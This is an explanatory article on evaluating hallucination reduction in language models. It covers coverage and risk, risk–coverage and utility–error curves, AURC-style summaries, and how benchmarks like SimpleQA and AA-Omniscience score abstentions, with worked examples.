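# Reporting hallucination mitigation on joint axes, and gains that reduce to abstention

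## Why a lower hallucination rate can mean fewer answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong (OpenAI, *Why language models hallucinate*, 2025). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Factual errors such as a wrong birthday, an invented book title or an award credited to the wrong person are extrinsic hallucinations.

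Developers usually report progress against factual hallucination as a fall in the hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of some total. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything has a hallucination rate of zero, and Kalai and colleagues mention this degenerate model as one that makes no errors. Real systems are nowhere near that extreme, but many of them abstain more often than they used to, and the rate alone doesn't show how much more.

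### Three grades for a short answer

The problem is easiest to see with short questions that have a single right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 such questions, including "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" To make the benchmark hard, the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong. A second person then had to reach the same answer independently. The researchers estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is still faulty.

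An automated grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response is correct if it names Weghorst and doesn't contradict the reference answer. It is incorrect if it gives Virgil van Dijk as the scorer, or if it names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. It is not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know" or a suggestion to search the web.

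Below, "abstention" means this third grade. A wrong answer counts as an error rather than an abstention, even if the model adds that it is unsure.

### Coverage, risk and their product

Suppose a model faces N questions, gets C right and W wrong, and leaves the rest unattempted. Five quantities follow.

- Coverage is (C + W) / N, the share of questions that the model answers.
- Risk is W / (C + W), the share of its answers that are wrong.
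- Attempted accuracy is C / (C + W), which is one minus risk.
- Accuracy is C / N, so an abstention counts against the model just as an error does.
- Error over all questions is W / N, so an abstention costs nothing.

The terms coverage and risk come from selective prediction, an older branch of machine learning about systems that may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formal picture, in which one part of the system produces an answer and another, the selector, determines whether to release it.

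The last quantity on the list, which OpenAI and others often call the hallucination rate, equals coverage times risk. It can therefore fall because the answers got better or because there are fewer of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* with two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first model has 0.05% error and 4.95% accuracy, and the second has 8% error and 72% accuracy. Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also get 99% right if it kept only its most confident answers.

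### The same problem in long answers

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of factual claims, so a single grade for the whole text is too coarse. Evaluators split the text into claims and check each against evidence, usually from a web search. Claim precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the average score when each true claim counts as one and each false claim as zero.

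Precision, like attempted accuracy, doesn't measure how much an answer leaves out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that an answer consisting of one correct fact scores 100%, as does an answer consisting of fifty, although the single fact is far easier to produce. They therefore also track detail level, the number of correct facts in the answer. Word count would be a poor substitute because false claims also make a text longer.

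The denominator of a hallucination rate can change within a single document. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports hallucination as a share of claims, as a share of responses with at least one major error, and, for SimpleQA, as a share of questions. The per-response rate is especially sensitive to length. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, a response of fifty claims would contain at least one error about 64% of the time and a response of ten claims about 18% of the time, even though the individual claims were equally reliable.

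### Two models on one test

In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, without web access. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly. Its predecessor, o4-mini, abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and answered 75% incorrectly. The remaining rows of the table follow from these figures.

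| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right, of all questions) | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Error over all questions | 26% | 75% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% | o4-mini |
| Attempted accuracy | 46% | 24% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Risk | 54% | 76% | gpt-5-thinking-mini |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but its error rate over all questions is almost three times as high. The difference in risk is much smaller. An answer from o4-mini was about 1.4 times as likely to be wrong as one from gpt-5-thinking-mini, whose answers were still wrong more often than right. Most of the gap between these two ratios comes from the difference in coverage.

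The system card, where these figures first appeared, describes the result as a significant improvement in abstention behaviour. The newer model abstained more, but the natural benchmark for whether it abstained well is a model that abstains at random.

### What random abstention would have achieved

Suppose someone took o4-mini's answers to 100 questions, 24 right and 75 wrong, and deleted 51 of the 99 at random to lower its coverage to 48%. Random deletion would remove right and wrong answers in proportion, leaving about 12 right and 36 wrong. The number of errors would fall by about half, but attempted accuracy would stay at 24%. Zhang and colleagues write that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate "without improving a single decision".

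At the same coverage, gpt-5-thinking-mini had 22 right answers and 26 wrong ones, which is clearly better than randomly filtering the older model's answers. But random filtering alone would have achieved about 39 points of the 49-point fall in errors between the two models. Only the other 10 or so points required a better method.

A stronger comparison than random deletion is o4-mini with its least confident answers withheld. If a filter could identify errors perfectly, deleting 51 wrong answers would leave o4-mini with 24 right and 24 wrong, an attempted accuracy of 50%. The newer model's 46% is below that maximum but above the 24% from random deletion. To match the newer model, o4-mini's filter would have to discard 49 wrong answers and only 2 right ones.

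An experiment on other models suggests that this may not be far out of reach. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran a consistency check on SimpleQA with four frontier models. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that right answers fell from 49% to 42% of all questions and wrong answers from about 44% to about 14%. The check therefore removed roughly two thirds of the wrong answers and one in seven of the right ones.

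If the filter had worked equally well on o4-mini, that model would have given about 21 right answers and 24 wrong ones per hundred questions. Its attempted accuracy would then be 46%, the same as gpt-5-thinking-mini's. This is an extrapolation from a different model, and a small model may well be worse at catching its own mistakes. But it shows that the two published results are compatible both with a newer model that is better at recognising its errors and with one that merely has a filter the older model could have used too.

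Kalai and colleagues find that the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, becomes more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt states how the test scores errors and abstentions. Its slightly lower accuracy without that information therefore seems to reflect its readiness to abstain, and it would probably have answered some of the skipped questions correctly.

### Operating points and frontiers

A system's operating point is the pair of values at which it runs, such as 48% coverage and 54% risk. One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. In the system card, gpt-5-thinking gets 55 answers right and 40 wrong per hundred questions, and OpenAI's earlier o3 gets 54 right and 46 wrong. On those two axes gpt-5-thinking dominates o3, so it ranks higher however heavily wrong answers are penalized.

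The two small models are harder to rank, because neither is better on both measures. Choosing o4-mini gives a user 2 more right answers per hundred questions but also 49 more wrong ones. Hardly anyone would want that trade, since it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Ranking the models still depends on a judgment about how harmful errors are, and summary scores build such a judgment into a single number.

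Ranking models by hallucination rate alone can put a less accurate model ahead of a more accurate one. The smallest model in the same family, gpt-5-thinking-nano, was wrong on 31% of questions, against 40% for gpt-5-thinking, so it appears to hallucinate less. But it was right on only 11%, against 55% for the larger model. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-nano answered about 26% correctly and gpt-5-thinking 58%.

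A frontier is the set of best attainable pairs on two axes, where one value can improve only if the other worsens. Most models can run at many operating points, because an operator can require more or less confidence before the model answers. These points form the model's risk–coverage curve. A stricter threshold only moves a model along its curve, while a better model has a better curve. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that claims of reduced hallucination often reflect models "simply sliding along the existing tradeoff curve", and they ask researchers to show higher utility at a fixed error rate instead.

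### Where a lower error count comes from

An error count can fall because the model has learned to correctly answer questions it used to get wrong. Right answers then rise by the same number, and coverage need not change. Of the two parts of selective prediction, the one that produces answers has improved.

The hallucination rate can also fall because the system detects its errors better. The model produces the same answers, but the selector withholds more of the wrong ones and fewer of the right ones. The consistency check on GPT-5 worked largely this way. It did not change the model's knowledge, and about four in five of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with slightly under half of GPT-5's answers overall.

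A system can also make fewer errors by producing less, either abstaining more often or writing shorter texts with fewer claims. It then gives fewer correct answers too. This is sensible in some settings, for instance when a wrong answer is dangerous and a missing one is a nuisance. But it is a choice about how to use a model, which anyone can make by setting a stricter threshold.

Actual improvements tend to mix these. Yona and colleagues argue that, for factual questions without search tools, most progress has come from models that encode more facts, and much less from better detection of the limits of that knowledge. This is a position paper's reading of the field and is open to dispute, but it fits the fact that a model's errors are hard to detect from within the model. The contributions to a particular method's improvement can be separated only by holding something constant. If two systems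 answer the same share of questions (matched coverage), answering fewer questions cannot explain a difference in risk. Zhang and colleagues observe that a lower risk must then come from generating fewer wrong answers or from withholding wrong answers rather than correct ones.

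## Risk–coverage curves and the price of removing errors

A risk–coverage curve shows every result an operator could get from a model just by changing the confidence required to answer, so it is the baseline a new method has to beat.

### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and its answers, sorted from most to least confident, are marked 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, where 1 is right and 0 is wrong. With a very strict confidence threshold, the model gives only the first answer and abstains on the other nine, so its coverage is 10% and its risk is zero. Lowering the threshold adds the remaining answers one at a time, in order. At each step, the risk is the fraction of answers given so far that are wrong.

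| Coverage | Answer just released | Risk | Risk under random abstention | Risk with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 30% | right | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| 50% | right | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | right | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | wrong | 29% | 40% | 14% |
| 80% | right | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | wrong | 33% | 40% | 33% |
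| 100% | wrong | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Random abstention leaves risk at 40% on average, so its curve is a flat line. A perfect selector releases all six right answers before any wrong one, so its risk stays at zero up to 60% coverage. The model's curve lies between the two. It matches the perfect selector from 80% coverage upwards because the two least confident answers are both wrong.

Risk doesn't always rise with coverage. It is 25% at 40% coverage but only 17% at 60%, so an operator has no reason to choose the 40% point. All three curves meet at 40% risk when the system answers every question. A better selector can't lower that risk, which depends only on how many questions the model gets right.

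### Where the curve comes from

Long before language models, C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition, described an optimal rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Hellman and Raviv summarize the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970). The system finds the most probable class and rejects the case if that probability is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, for example, the system should reject whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%.

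Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated directly from the rejection rates, because cases at the threshold have a known chance of being wrong and each additional rejection therefore removes a known fraction of an error. The calculation requires the probabilities to be exactly right, and Chow assumed that the underlying distributions were fully known.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that assumption and asked which pairs of risk and coverage a learning algorithm can guarantee from a limited number of examples. Rejecting everything gives zero risk, so they looked for zero risk at a useful coverage. They assumed the labels contain no noise and one of the candidate rules is perfect. Their strategy answers only when all the rules that fit the training examples agree. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the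 share of rejected cases shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. There are infinitely many linear classifiers, and for these they found a distribution on which any guarantee of zero risk forces the system to reject everything. They concluded that very low risk may in general require very low coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Given a trained network and a confidence score, their method uses labelled examples to search for a threshold that keeps risk below a chosen target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it answered everything. With a guarantee that risk would stay below 1% with 99.9% probability, the system still answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those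 wrong.

The choice of confidence score made a large difference on ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked the same network's answers by two different scores, so the whole difference in risk came from the selector. At 60% coverage, risk was 10% when they used the network's highest output probability and more than 20% when they used the variation between repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

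Zhang and colleagues use the same two axes for language models, treating a withheld answer like a rejected image.

### Calibration and discrimination

Chow's rule needs a calibrated confidence score, meaning one that is a true probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sets its threshold from labelled examples, so it needs only discrimination, meaning that the score tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Many studies of language models report calibration, although the shape of the risk–coverage curve depends on discrimination.

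The ten answers show that calibration and the risk–coverage curve can vary independently. Suppose the model gives every answer a confidence of 60%. Six of the ten are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so the operator can do no better than the flat line of random abstention. If the model instead keeps its original order but halves every confidence score, its curve stays the same because the order hasn't changed, even though its calibration is ruined.

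The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In the original order, the right answer ranks higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

### One number for the whole curve

Researchers often want to rank methods without comparing whole curves. AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, averages risk over all coverages:

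AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

Here r(c) is the risk at coverage c. For the ten answers, AURC is approximately 0.19, the mean of the ten risks in the table. Random abstention scores 0.40 and a perfect selector 0.11.

Because AURC is an average, it doesn't show whether two models' risk–coverage curves cross. A second model might also get six of ten questions right, but with its most confident answer wrong and its other three errors last (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Its AURC is 0.36, nearly twice that of the first model. Yet at 70% coverage its risk is only 14%, half the first model's 29%, and the two models have the same risk at every other coverage from 40% upwards. The second model's higher AURC comes entirely from coverages of 30% and below, where few question-answering services would operate.

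*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of a system's expected risk when its target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. If an operator needs the system to answer at least half of all questions, half of the coverage levels in that average are irrelevant.

AURC also weights confident errors heavily. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites it as an average in which each error has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with lower confidence. An error at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one more confident than 99% of answers has 4.6. Confident errors may well deserve extra weight, but few people who report AURC have chosen this amount.

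One correction, excess AURC, subtracts the score of a perfect selector, which leaves 0.08 for the first model. It was meant to measure only the ranking, independent of the model's accuracy, but later work found that accuracy still affects the result. Another, normalized AURC, rescales the excess so that a perfect selector scores 0 and random abstention scores 1, which gives the first model 0.26. Neither changes the relative weight of confident errors.

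Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace the problem to risk itself, whose denominator shrinks as coverage falls. They replace it with wrong answers as a share of all questions and call the resulting area AUGRC. This is the same error over all questions that is so misleading as a single hallucination rate. It causes less trouble here because coverage is on the other axis. If a is accuracy at full coverage, then

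AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Better discrimination lowers the first term, and both better discrimination and more knowledge lower the total. The first model scores 0.12 and the second 0.14, a much smaller gap than under AURC.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC gave the better ranking to the method with lower accuracy and worse discrimination. This was due to a handful of very confident errors, out of 446 in all, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Factual benchmarks such as SimpleQA could have the same problem, since a good model may be very confident on some of the questions where the reference answer is wrong.

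AUGRC still averages over coverages that nobody uses. Traub and colleagues suggest computing a partial area when some range of risk or coverage is irrelevant. A partial area helps an operator with known requirements, but only the curves show where the ranking of two methods reverses.

### What removing errors costs

In their position paper of May 2026, Yona and colleagues instead plot utility, the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, and error rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly. The curve shows directly how many right answers are lost for each wrong answer removed.

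They illustrate it with 25,000 simulated answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a distribution that leans high, Beta(1.8, 1.0), and for wrong answers from one that leans low, Beta(1.0, 1.3). They chose the two distributions, which overlap heavily, to resemble confidence profiles measured in real language models. They then adjusted the scores with isotonic regression, which brings stated confidence into line with actual accuracy without reversing the order of any two answers. This made calibration nearly perfect, so any remaining loss had to come from the scores' weak discrimination between right and wrong answers.

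The simulated model has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, it must discard 52% of its right answers. Random abstention would discard 80%, so the confidence scores do help. Yona and colleagues call the loss of right answers a utility tax. They put it at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85 and find that it drops below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95.

Both of their measures, including the 5% target, use all questions as the denominator, not just those answered. After the cut, the simulated system answers about 36% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so its coverage is 41% and its risk is 12%, or about one wrong answer in eight. With the same two distributions, reducing risk itself to 5% would require discarding about 97% of the right answers, compared with 52% for the original target. The 97% figure depends heavily on the extreme upper end of the assumed distributions and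 shouldn't be taken as a prediction for any real model, but the gap shows how much the choice of denominator affects the result.

The simulation's AUROC of 0.71 is near the low end of the published range. Yona and colleagues report that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. One study they cite found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Others found at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. These models are now old.

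The consistency check on GPT-5 is a more recent comparison. It removed about two thirds of the errors and lost one right answer in seven (about 14%), while the simulated model would lose about 38% of its right answers for the same proportional cut in errors. Agreement between GPT-5's two answers, treated as a confidence score with two levels, has an AUROC of about 0.77. However, the check did not reach the four-fifths cut in errors required in the simulation.

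In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for semantic entropy, a score that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones, barely better than chance. The analysis focused on answers that models gave with at least 95% probability, where errors are hardest to detect, so the result may exaggerate the general problem. Zhang and colleagues found that semantic entropy was a strong filter on their own models, at least one of which was instruction-tuned.

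### Three recommendations

Yona and colleagues ask researchers who claim to reduce hallucinations to plot the full utility–error curve, show higher utility than the baseline at a fixed error rate, and test for side effects on other abilities.

The curve is worth plotting because every common summary can hide how many right answers are lost when errors are removed. Calibration measures don't show whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC does, but it averages over all thresholds. Of the two ten-answer models above, the first has the higher AUROC, 0.83 against 0.75. But to cut its wrong answers from four to one, the first model must also withhold a right answer, while the second loses none. If the operator wants no errors at all, the first model does better, because it can still give three answers, while the second can give none because its most confident answer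 is wrong.

A utility–error curve contains the same information as a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is utility plus error rate, and risk is error rate divided by coverage. The utility–error curve is newer, and its main advantage is that it shows the loss of right answers directly on an axis.

Comparing utility at a fixed error rate is the most useful of the three proposals for judging a claimed gain. A method that only raises the threshold can't pass this test. It doesn't show why a method passes, though, since either new knowledge or a better selector can be enough.

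Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers measure side effects on a range of other tasks, because a curve on a single benchmark cannot reveal them. A model that learns to decline obscure questions may also become evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful with code and creative writing.

### Knowledge or caution

Yona and colleagues also plot published results for real models on SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 revision of SimpleQA, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and attempted accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that never abstains lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Most frontier models lie close to it, with high coverage and many errors. A smaller group abstains often and has higher attempted accuracy but lower accuracy. No model comes near the corner where both are high. Yona and colleagues attribute this to weak discrimination and argue that models which aim for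 factuality must move left, losing correct answers, rather than up.

But the corner would be empty even if discrimination were perfect. A model that knew half the answers and abstained on the rest would have an attempted accuracy of 100% and an accuracy of 50%, which would put it at the top of the plot, halfway along. Only a model that also knew nearly everything could reach the corner. The plot also shows each model at only one operating point, so it can't show what any of them would lose by abstaining more.

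Earlier results on the original SimpleQA look better than this reading suggests. The step from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini and the consistency check on GPT-5 each raised attempted accuracy by about 22 points while lowering overall accuracy by no more than 7. Neither brought attempted accuracy close to 100%, and only that part of the argument holds.

Yona and colleagues claim that most past gains came from added knowledge, which shifts the risk–coverage curve, and that reported reductions in hallucination "often" only move a model along its existing curve. The two claims are compatible if the first is about successive generations of models and the second is about methods presented as reducing hallucination. The researchers don't measure how much of any model's improvement came from knowledge and how much from discrimination, or count how many published methods failed to shift the curve.

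Their evidence for the knowledge claim is indirect. They cite the AUROC values, detectors that stop working on new kinds of questions, an experiment in which training a model to confess its misdeeds didn't get it to confess hallucinations, and findings that longer reasoning can increase hallucination. This suggests that detecting errors is hard, but it doesn't establish that better detection contributed little to past gains, let alone how much knowledge contributed.

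OpenAI's figures fit the claim that models moved along the risk–coverage curve better than the claim that they know more. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by about six points but right answers rose by only about one, so most of the fall came from abstention. In the smaller pair of models, right answers fell. However, accuracy understates what a model knows if the model abstains on questions it could have answered, and two pairs of neighbouring models from one company aren't enough to establish how the field progressed over several years.

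Zhang and colleagues provide the best support for the importance of answering ability. They found that, at matched coverage, abstention training beat strong filters mainly because the trained models answered better. This doesn't show that the models learned new facts, since training can also help a model recall what it already encodes. The claim about knowledge is therefore plausible but so far unmeasured. The other claim, that methods often move along the curve, relies on experienced researchers' judgment of how often this happens, and each method has to be checked individually.

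### Whether better probes could lower the price

The number of correct answers withheld to remove a given number of errors depends on the confidence score used. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information needed to separate truth from error, and they would rather have models express doubt in their answers than withhold them. They also discuss the objection that the information exists but researchers haven't yet found a good way to read it.

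Researchers usually read a model's internal representation of truth with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer is right. Defenders of probes argue that training encourages language models to represent truth because doing so helps them predict text. If so, a better probe would improve discrimination between right and wrong answers and lower the whole risk–coverage curve without adding any knowledge. Yona and colleagues accept that this might ease the trade-off, but they doubt it will help much, because it requires a representation of truth that works across the long tail of obscure facts, and existing probes generalize poorly.

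Huang and colleagues tracked which token Mistral-7B favoured at each layer, for answers whose final probability was at least 95%. Right and wrong answers looked much alike until the final layers, so there was no early warning of an error. But projecting each layer onto the vocabulary shows only which word the model favours. A probe trained to detect errors could use other information in the same activations.

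Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is more encouraging. Across five pairs of models and about 22,000 questions, instruction tuning increased the number of errors made with at least 95% confidence by a factor of 10 to 35. Mistral-7B went from 97 such errors to 1,366. If base models are less confident when they are wrong, then some of the poor discrimination in finished models comes from training rather than from a limit on what a model can represent. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that training for accuracy often weakened a model's own confidence signals, but that a probe refitted to the trained model recovered most of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The refitting used labelled examples, so it doesn't show whether a probe can work on kinds of questions missing from those examples.

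## Reporting correct, wrong and unattempted answers together

Drawing a risk–coverage curve requires a confidence score for every answer, and most published test results don't include these scores. They give only the percentages of questions each model got right, got wrong and did not attempt, which is a single operating point on the curve. Ranking models requires combining these percentages into one number, and whoever chooses the formula decides how much an abstention is worth compared with a right or wrong answer.

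### Three benchmarks and their formulas

Let C be the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues summarize the grades in an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy:

F = 2C / (2C + 2W + A)

A harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't score well if only one of them is high. A model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model with an attempted accuracy of 80% needs to get only 19% of all questions right to reach the same score.

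Wei and colleagues also describe a penalty score, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p. The average is (C − pW) / N, where N is the number of questions. They think this score avoids the F-score's main loophole, described below, but the choice of p is somewhat arbitrary. At p = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, and none of the eight models they tested came close to that.

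In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) kept the three grades and the F-score but cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), corrected faulty reference answers and favored questions that leading models got wrong.

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a penalty instead. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They add a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. If P is the number of these, the Omniscience Index is

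100 × (C − W) / (C + P + W + A)

This is the penalty score with p = 1, on a scale from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues also publish a hallucination rate, W / (P + W + A). Its denominator counts only the questions that the model did not get fully right, rather than all questions or all attempted ones.

### The confidence at which guessing pays

These formulas differ in how confident a model must be for answering to score better, on average, than abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention as an error, so any chance of being right is enough. Error over all questions counts an abstention as a success, so answering can never improve the result. Correct minus wrong scores an abstention halfway between a correct and a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the answer is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of p for each wrong answer, the break-even confidence is p /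 (1 + p), which is 90% for p = 9.

Under the F-score, the value of an abstention depends on how the model does on the other questions. Wei and colleagues prove that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the score, but their formula implies a lower threshold. Answering one more question adds 1 to the denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. The expected score therefore rises whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right, so weak models have the most to gain from guessing.

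The Omniscience hallucination rate goes up when a model that makes some errors replaces an abstention with a right answer, because W stays the same while the denominator shrinks. The rate is meant to measure how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it lacks the answer. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but the rate treats every abstention as a case where the model lacked the answer, including those where it would have been right.

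Suppose system A gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 10, while system B gets 35 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 50.

| Score | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 50% | 35% | A |
| F-score | half the current F-score | 53% | 47% | A |
| Correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | 50% | +10 | +20 | B |
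| Penalty score with p = 9, per 100 questions | 90% | −310 | −100 | B |
| Attempted accuracy | current attempted accuracy | 56% | 70% | B |
| Error over all questions | never | 40% | 15% | B |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | never | 80% | 23% | B |

System A gives 15 more right answers than System B but also 25 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm (p = 9), both systems do worse than one that never answers.

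Real models produce the same kind of disagreement. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost identical F-scores, 28.3 and 28.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 28% of questions and wrong on 69%. Claude Opus 4 was right on 19%, wrong on 16%, and abstained on the rest. Few people choosing between them would consider them equal, whichever they preferred. Correct minus wrong separates them, giving about −41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and +3 for Claude Opus 4.

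### Scores that random abstention can improve

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would score zero on their index and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested. They consider this a minor problem because no real model came close to never answering. One model attempted 42% of the questions, and the rest attempted at least 65%.

The problem extends beyond the extreme case, because any model with more wrong answers than right ones can raise its index by withholding answers at random, which moves C − W towards zero. Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, so nearly all the others could have raised theirs this way.

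In the launch results from November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was right on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which implies that it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was right on 16% and had a hallucination rate of 26%, which implies that it was wrong on about 22%. Haiku scores higher on the index, at roughly −6 against −10. Yet deleting 57% of GPT-5's answers at random would have left it right on about 17% of all questions and wrong on 21%, almost exactly Haiku's result, and would have lowered its hallucination rate from 81% to about 25%.

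An answer from Haiku was therefore about as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5, even though Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's. Jackson and colleagues describe Haiku as a lower-knowledge, higher-reliability model that may suit systems with search tools, because it would pass on more of the questions it can't answer. That could still be true, since Haiku probably knows less than GPT-5 and so may have needed to choose its questions well to reach the same attempted accuracy. We can't tell from the three grades, because they don't show how a model would have answered the questions it skipped.

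### The Refusal Index

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, obtain the missing information by running the test twice. The model may abstain in the first run, but in the second it must answer the questions it skipped. Their Refusal Index ("refusal" is their word for abstention) is the Spearman rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of answering it wrong. The index equals 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two probabilities are unrelated.

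Neither probability is visible from one or two runs, so Pan and colleagues need an assumption. They suppose that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to abstain and one for its tendency to err. The model abstains if the first score exceeds a threshold and errs if the second exceeds another. After rescaling, the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, an arrangement known as a Gaussian copula. The researchers find the ρ that makes the observed counts most likely and convert it into a rank correlation:

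Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose system B, when forced to answer the 50 questions it skipped, gets 15 right and 35 wrong. With its original 35 right and 15 wrong answers, B now has 50 right and 50 wrong. If abstention and error were unrelated, B would have skipped and then got wrong 25% of all questions, but the actual share is 35%. For thresholds that split the questions in half, the joint normal distribution gives this share as ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/2π, so ρ is 0.59 and the Refusal Index is 0.57.

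The same assumption produces an accuracy–refusal curve, which shows how the share of questions answered correctly falls as abstention rises. For system B, the curve starts at 50% when the system answers everything, passes through about 45% at an abstention rate of 25% and 35% at an abstention rate of 50%, and ends at zero. Random abstention would give a straight line between the same endpoints, and a higher index means a curve that stays further above that line. This is the utility–error curve in another form, since the share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions. However, a utility–error curve uses a measured confidence score, while Pan and colleagues extrapolate from one operating point.

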